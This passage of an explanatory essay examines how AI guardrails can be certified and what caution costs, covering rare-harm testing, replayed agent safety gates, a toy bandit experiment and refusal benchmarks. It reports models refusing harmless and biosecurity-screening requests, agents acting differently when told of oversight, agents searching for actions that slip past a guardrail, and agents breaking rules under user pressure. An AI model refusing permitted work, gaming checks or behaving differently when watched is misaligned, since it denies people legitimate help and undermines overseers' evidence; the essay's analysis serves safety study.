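$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})} \;\approx\; 3{,}000{,}000$$

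The conformal rule needs only about a million cases to meet the same target, because it limits the average risk rather than giving 95% confidence about a particular calibrated system.

Three million one-minute trials would take 5.7 years on one machine or about two days on 1,000. If each trial has to cover a month of operation, the total is 250,000 years. A system that is barely safe enough will also probably fail the test. Even if its true harm rate is one in two million, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through three million trials without harm. To have a 95% chance of passing, it has to be about 58 times safer than the claim requires.

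This test is a likelihood-ratio set in which the theories are the possible harm rates and the forecaster always predicts "no harm" with certainty. After n harmless trials, a rate p stays in the set if (1 − p)ⁿ is at least δ. Developers may therefore check the results after every trial and stop when they like. But a single harmful trial reduces the forecaster's score to zero, and after that no harm rate above zero can leave the set. A forecaster that assigns harm a probability of one in ten million avoids this problem. The test then needs about 3.3 million trials if none causes harm, and about 5.9 million if one does.

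### Rare harms and changing conditions

| Method | What it limits | What it needs | What a poor q costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio set | Harm from each action | A true theory, its likelihood and a complete search | More blocked actions |
| PAC-Bayes | Average error rate | Independent labelled examples | A higher limit |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss on the next case | Exchangeable labelled cases | A stricter setting |
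| Direct testing | Harm rate of the tested system | Independent trials under the conditions of use | More failed tests |

The likelihood-ratio set is the only one of these methods that covers individual actions in a changing environment, but it requires a true theory of whatever is changing. The other methods need no theory of the world, but they assume that future cases resemble past ones, and they need someone to recognise harm when it occurs. Nobody can label a million actions that might cause a catastrophe by trying them out. Developers can use simulations or near misses instead, but they then have to show that these are a good guide to real catastrophes.

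Small changes matter a lot when the target risk is low. A change that affects one case in 1,000 could raise a certified risk of one in a million about a thousandfold. An agent that searches for actions that pass the guardrail causes such a change.

### What an agent's records can certify

Developers already have records of how their agents behave, and these might serve as the trials. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what developers can conclude from such records about a proposed change, such as a stricter safety gate. In the study, an agent ran commands in a sandbox while a second model scored each command for risk. An episode (one recorded run) counted as harmful if the agent carried out a command that broke the policy.

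A gate that ends the episode when a score is too high is relatively easy to assess, because developers can replay each record up to the point where the gate would have triggered, and stopping there prevents any later harm. But the record must show when harm occurred, not just whether it did, or developers can't tell whether the gate would have acted in time. Without the timing, the harm limit that Zhao and colleagues could certify was up to 2.5 times higher. Collecting more episodes doesn't help, because two systems with different risks can produce identical records.

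A gate that refuses a command and lets the agent try again is harder to evaluate from records, because the agent may then do something that appears in none of them. With 7,200 recorded episodes, Zhao and colleagues couldn't decide whether either of two such gates was acceptable. They then restored the sandbox to the moment of each refusal and ran only the rest of the episode. This led to the same decisions as live tests and took half as many calls to the agent, not counting the calls used to make the records.

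These reruns predicted the gates' harm rates to within 1.5 percentage points, which is useful for ordinary policy violations but 15,000 times too coarse for a one-in-a-million claim. The study recorded about 49,000 episodes across 16 runs. Even if all of them had been independent, harm-free trials of a single system, they would have shown only that its harm rate was below about one in 16,000.

Imperfect restoration can also add error to the estimated harm rate. If restored episodes differ from live ones by a total variation distance of γ, this error can be as large as γ times the share of episodes that continue after a refusal. When that share is 10%, γ must be below one in 100,000 to keep the error below one in a million. Confirming this would take about 300,000 comparisons with no deviations, even if deviations were easy to recognise.

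The reruns also assume that the agent doesn't know about the change in advance. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate, their predictions no longer matched its live behaviour. The predictions failed in a similar way when the reruns started from a clean workspace but the real one was shared with other agents. They conclude that results carry over only to signs of oversight that were present in testing. If an agent behaves more carefully whenever it can tell it is being tested, three million harm-free trials may be very weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

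## How much usefulness does pessimism cost?

A guardrail that blocks every action satisfies any safety bound, so a bound is useful only if the system can still do its job. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on the toy problem mentioned earlier, which is small enough that the posterior can be computed exactly.

### The exploding bandit

A bandit is a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and learns from the rewards how good each arm is. This one has ten arms, each described by a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see. A hidden list of the same length determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both have a 1, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a separate theory,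 and all have the same prior weight.

If a reward exceeds a limit E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set E to the expected value of the best arm's average reward, about 4.1, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The agent chooses at random among the permitted arms, favouring those it estimates will give higher rewards.

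They ran 10,000 episodes and compared four kinds of guardrail, each with several values of the rejection threshold C.

| Guardrail | Harm estimate that it compares with C | Deaths and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | Harm under the true theory | Almost no deaths when C is small, many when C is 0.1 |
| Average | Posterior predictive harm | No deaths when C is small; frequent deaths and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail when C is larger |
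| Joint score | Harm under the theory with the highest posterior × harm | About as cautious as the plausible set with a small α |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Highest harm in a large set | Rejects almost everything, so few deaths and little reward, even when C is larger |
| Plausible set, middling α | Highest harm in a smaller set | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Harm under the leading theory or a few theories | Rarely rejects an arm, so frequent deaths |

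Taking more risk earned more reward up to a point. With C at 0.1 and a high α, the agent died so early that its total reward began to fall.

Even the cheating guardrail, which has perfect information, allowed many deaths when C was 0.1. Bengio and colleagues explain this in a footnote. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{25} \approx 0.93$$

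To keep the risk below 5% for a whole episode, C would have to be about 0.002.

### Did any useful setting have a guarantee?

The harm bound requires α to be below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, which is δ/1,024 here. With δ at 5%, α must be below about 0.00005. An α of 0.001 or more gives no guarantee, because the bound would require a δ above 100%.

At the first step, all 1,024 theories have the same weight, so the nth-ranked theory is in the plausible set if n is at most 1/α. Any α small enough for a guarantee therefore puts every theory in the set. For a given arm, the most alarming theory has a 1 everywhere the arm does. The guardrail then has to treat an arm with five 1s as if its average reward were 5, which would mean an 81% chance of an explosion. With C at 0.1, it allows only arms with at most two 1s.

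| Guardrail at the first step | Arms allowed, C = 0.1 | All ten arms rejected | Arms allowed, C = 0.01 | All ten arms rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 53% | 3% | 24% | 20% |
| Average | 38% | 1% | 5% | 57% |
| Plausible set with a guarantee | 5% | 57% | 1% | 90% |

With C at 0.1, a guardrail with a guarantee would end more than half of all episodes before the agent had done anything. About half of the arms are within the limit, but the guardrail allows only one in 20. The intermediate settings that behaved like the average must therefore have had an α too large for the theorem to apply. No setting in this experiment could have had the guarantee and been nearly as useful as the average.

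A middling α can also make the plausible set arbitrary. With α at 0.1, the set contains only ten of the 1,024 theories at the first step, and since all the weights are equal, the tie-breaking rule determines which ten. This may help explain why these settings sometimes led to more deaths and less reward than the average did.

The theorem is a worst-case result. Bengio and colleagues found that, with larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate matched or exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees, except on the dangerous arms.

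### Why caution may not fade with data

A cautious guardrail may not relax as evidence accumulates, because a blocked action produces no evidence, so a theory that predicts harm from it can remain plausible forever.

This happens in the bandit when, for example, C is 0.1 and the only permitted arm has ones in the third and seventh positions. Its rewards depend only on those two positions of the hidden list and provide no information about the other eight. All 256 combinations of zeros and ones in those eight positions stay equally likely, however often the agent chooses the arm. If another arm has three or more ones in those eight positions, some plausible theory will always give it a harm probability above 13%, and the guardrail will never allow it.

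In a larger collection of theories, the alarmist copies described earlier have the same effect. A copy that adds k bits to the true theory to predict disaster from an untried action stays in the plausible set as long as

$$2^{-k}\,P_t(i^*) \;\ge\; \alpha$$

If the true theory is 300 bits long and α is just below the earlier limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹², a false alarm of up to 304 bits can survive once the true theory has most of the weight. In plain text, 304 bits is 38 characters, enough for "explodes if valve 7 opens on a Tuesday". A more complicated true theory requires a smaller α, which allows longer false alarms to survive.

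Trying the action would help, but it could take a very long time. Suppose a false theory starts with ten extra bits and predicts a 10% chance of harm each time the valve opens. With the same α, about 1,900 harmless openings would remove it from the set. If C is one in a million, a theory that predicts a two-in-a-million chance of harm is also enough to stop the valve from being opened, and removing it would take about 100 million harmless openings. The guardrail would have to allow these openings, or somebody else would have to do them.

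### False alarms when harm is rare

A guardrail with a low rate of false alarms can still block far more harmless actions than harmful ones if nearly all actions are harmless. Suppose it checks a million actions, ten of which would cause harm. If it catches all ten and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest, it blocks about 20,000 harmless actions, or 2,000 for every harmful one.

If a person spends five minutes reviewing each blocked action, the reviews will take about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. Only one blocked action in 2,001 will be harmful, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless ones in a row may approve that one too. For half of the blocked actions to be harmful, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.001%.

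False alarms also add up within a task. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 2% chance of a false rejection, the guardrail will interrupt 64% of tasks at least once.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the example, the guardrail is justified if preventing one harmful action is worth more than completing 2,000 harmless ones. Preventing an explosion at a chemical plant would easily meet that condition, but preventing a mistaken hotel booking probably wouldn't.

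### How often do current models refuse harmless requests?

Language models already refuse some harmless requests, even though they come with no mathematical guarantee of safety. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of harmless requests on XSTest, an older set of test prompts, and between 15.2% and 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals.

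The XSTest rates count only refusals the models wrote themselves. A provider may also block a request with a separate classifier before the model finishes answering, or filter the answer afterwards. A published refusal rate can combine all three, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a separate guardrail causes.

Refusals are common in biology, where harmless and dangerous work can look alike. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that models refused legitimate research requests in 845 of 4,226 trials (20%) and complied only partially in another 18%. Three models refused more than half of these requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not increase with risk.

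Refusals can even hinder safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to screen 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to process 57 of the stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, which left almost half of the 200 unscreened. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 stand-ins and 18 harmless sequences, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

Researchers chose many of these prompts because they were likely to trigger refusals, so refusals should be rarer in ordinary use. None of the models used a Bayesian guardrail. But the results suggest that harmful requests are still difficult to separate from harmless ones that resemble them. A guardrail with the same difficulty would have to block more harmless requests to give a guarantee.

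### When guardrails cost nothing

Guardrails don't always make a system less useful. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested symbolic guardrails, which enforce exact rules in ordinary code. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked.

The three benchmarks covered airline customer service, an in-car voice assistant and electronic medical records. In every test, the agent's instructions included the full rules. In 20% to 78% of tasks, agents without guardrails still broke rules that code could have enforced. The rates were highest when a simulated user tried to make the agent break a rule. The guardrails made these violations impossible by construction.

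| Benchmark | Model | Tasks | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 50 | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 50 | 68% | 70% |
| Voice assistant | GPT-5 | 100 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 300 | 59% | 67% |

Task success rose in all four comparisons, but neither airline result was statistically significant, and the airline improvement with GPT-5 was a single task. In the medical test, an agent with more general tools and no guardrails succeeded in 64% of tasks, which was not significantly different from 67%. Each run cost about $80, so the researchers could afford only a limited number, and they warn that their tests may detect only large effects. The evidence is therefore consistent with a small benefit or no effect, and can't exclude a small loss on some tasks.

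Hong and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from error messages. When the code blocks an action, the message names the rule the action would break, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result. Retrying is safe here because the check is exact, which leaves no underestimate of harm for repeated attempts to exploit.

The main difference from a Bayesian guardrail is that the rules are known. Nobody has to infer whether a ticket belongs to a customer, so the most alarming theory about who owns it is irrelevant. Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements they considered (74%), and that 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks. The other 33 requirements depended on judgement, such as the rule that an agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

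### The price of robustness

Optimisation researchers call the performance that a plan gives up to withstand uncertainty the *price of robustness*. Suppose 100 pipes feed a tank, and each may deliver up to one litre more or less than planned. A tank that can take the worst case needs 100 litres of spare capacity. If the errors are independent and average zero, a standard inequality shows that 31 litres are enough with 99% probability:

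$$\sqrt{2 \times 100 \times \ln 100} \;\approx\; 30.3$$

Accepting a 1% risk of overflow therefore reduces the 100 litres needed by more than two-thirds. This reduction depends on the pipes varying independently. If one faulty pump can make them all deliver too much, the tank needs the full 100 litres again.

A guardrail that uses the most alarming plausible theory cannot regain usefulness in the same way. Errors in separate pipes partly cancel, but only one theory is true, and errors in the others do not offset the harm it predicts. Raising α makes the guardrail less cautious by leaving out unlikely theories. The true theory may be among them, which is why the useful settings in the bandit had no guarantee.

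### Can a pessimistic system compete?

Bengio argues for optimism on the grounds that some of the caution comes from limited computation, which will become cheaper. A developer who can prove that the approximate weights are wrong by at most a factor of two, instead of ten, can use an α five times larger. More computation can also remove false alarms from branch and bound. According to the results for symbolic guardrails, a system with good rules may be safer without being less useful, and customers in risk-averse industries may prefer it.

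The bandit is a reason for doubt because its posterior was exact, so inference error caused none of the caution and more computation would not have allowed a single extra arm. The caution came from theories that the data had not yet separated, and an agent can't collect the data to separate them if the guardrail stops it from acting. A rival without such a guardrail could try the blocked actions, learn which ones are harmless and improve. If an accident mostly harms other people, the rival's developer would also get the benefits of speed while bearing only part of the risk.

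Pessimistic systems therefore seem most likely to be competitive where tasks are narrow, rules are clear and accidents are expensive for the operator. General-purpose assistants don't meet these conditions, and a company that added a strict guardrail to one would probably lose customers to less cautious competitors unless regulators required every company to do the same.

### Ways to reduce the cost

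Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor as a remedy, who could provide the missing evidence by carrying out actions that the guardrail would block. But these demonstrations remove false alarms only about the kinds of action the mentor takes. The mentor also has to know that the actions are safe, and might need to give a huge number of demonstrations, as the 100 million valve openings suggest.

Developers could also collect more data about harm from accident reports, near misses and simulations, which can discredit false alarms without exposing anyone to danger. A shared cause of harm can make evidence about one action relevant to many others. In the bandit, for example, each position of the hidden list affects several arms. But simulated trials count as evidence about the real plant only if the simulator models the danger correctly, which is one of the questions in dispute.

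Restricting a system to a narrower domain makes rules easier to write and leaves fewer theories to consider. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for AI agents and found only five with checkable rules that applied across all of an agent's tasks. All five covered specialised agents. But a narrower collection of theories is more likely to leave out the true one, which might involve a blocked pipe outside the part of the plant that the model covers.

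Precise rules can also reduce usefulness. Hong and colleagues suggest that developers could make the compensation rule enforceable by blocking payment until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I'd like some money back for the delay" would get nothing.
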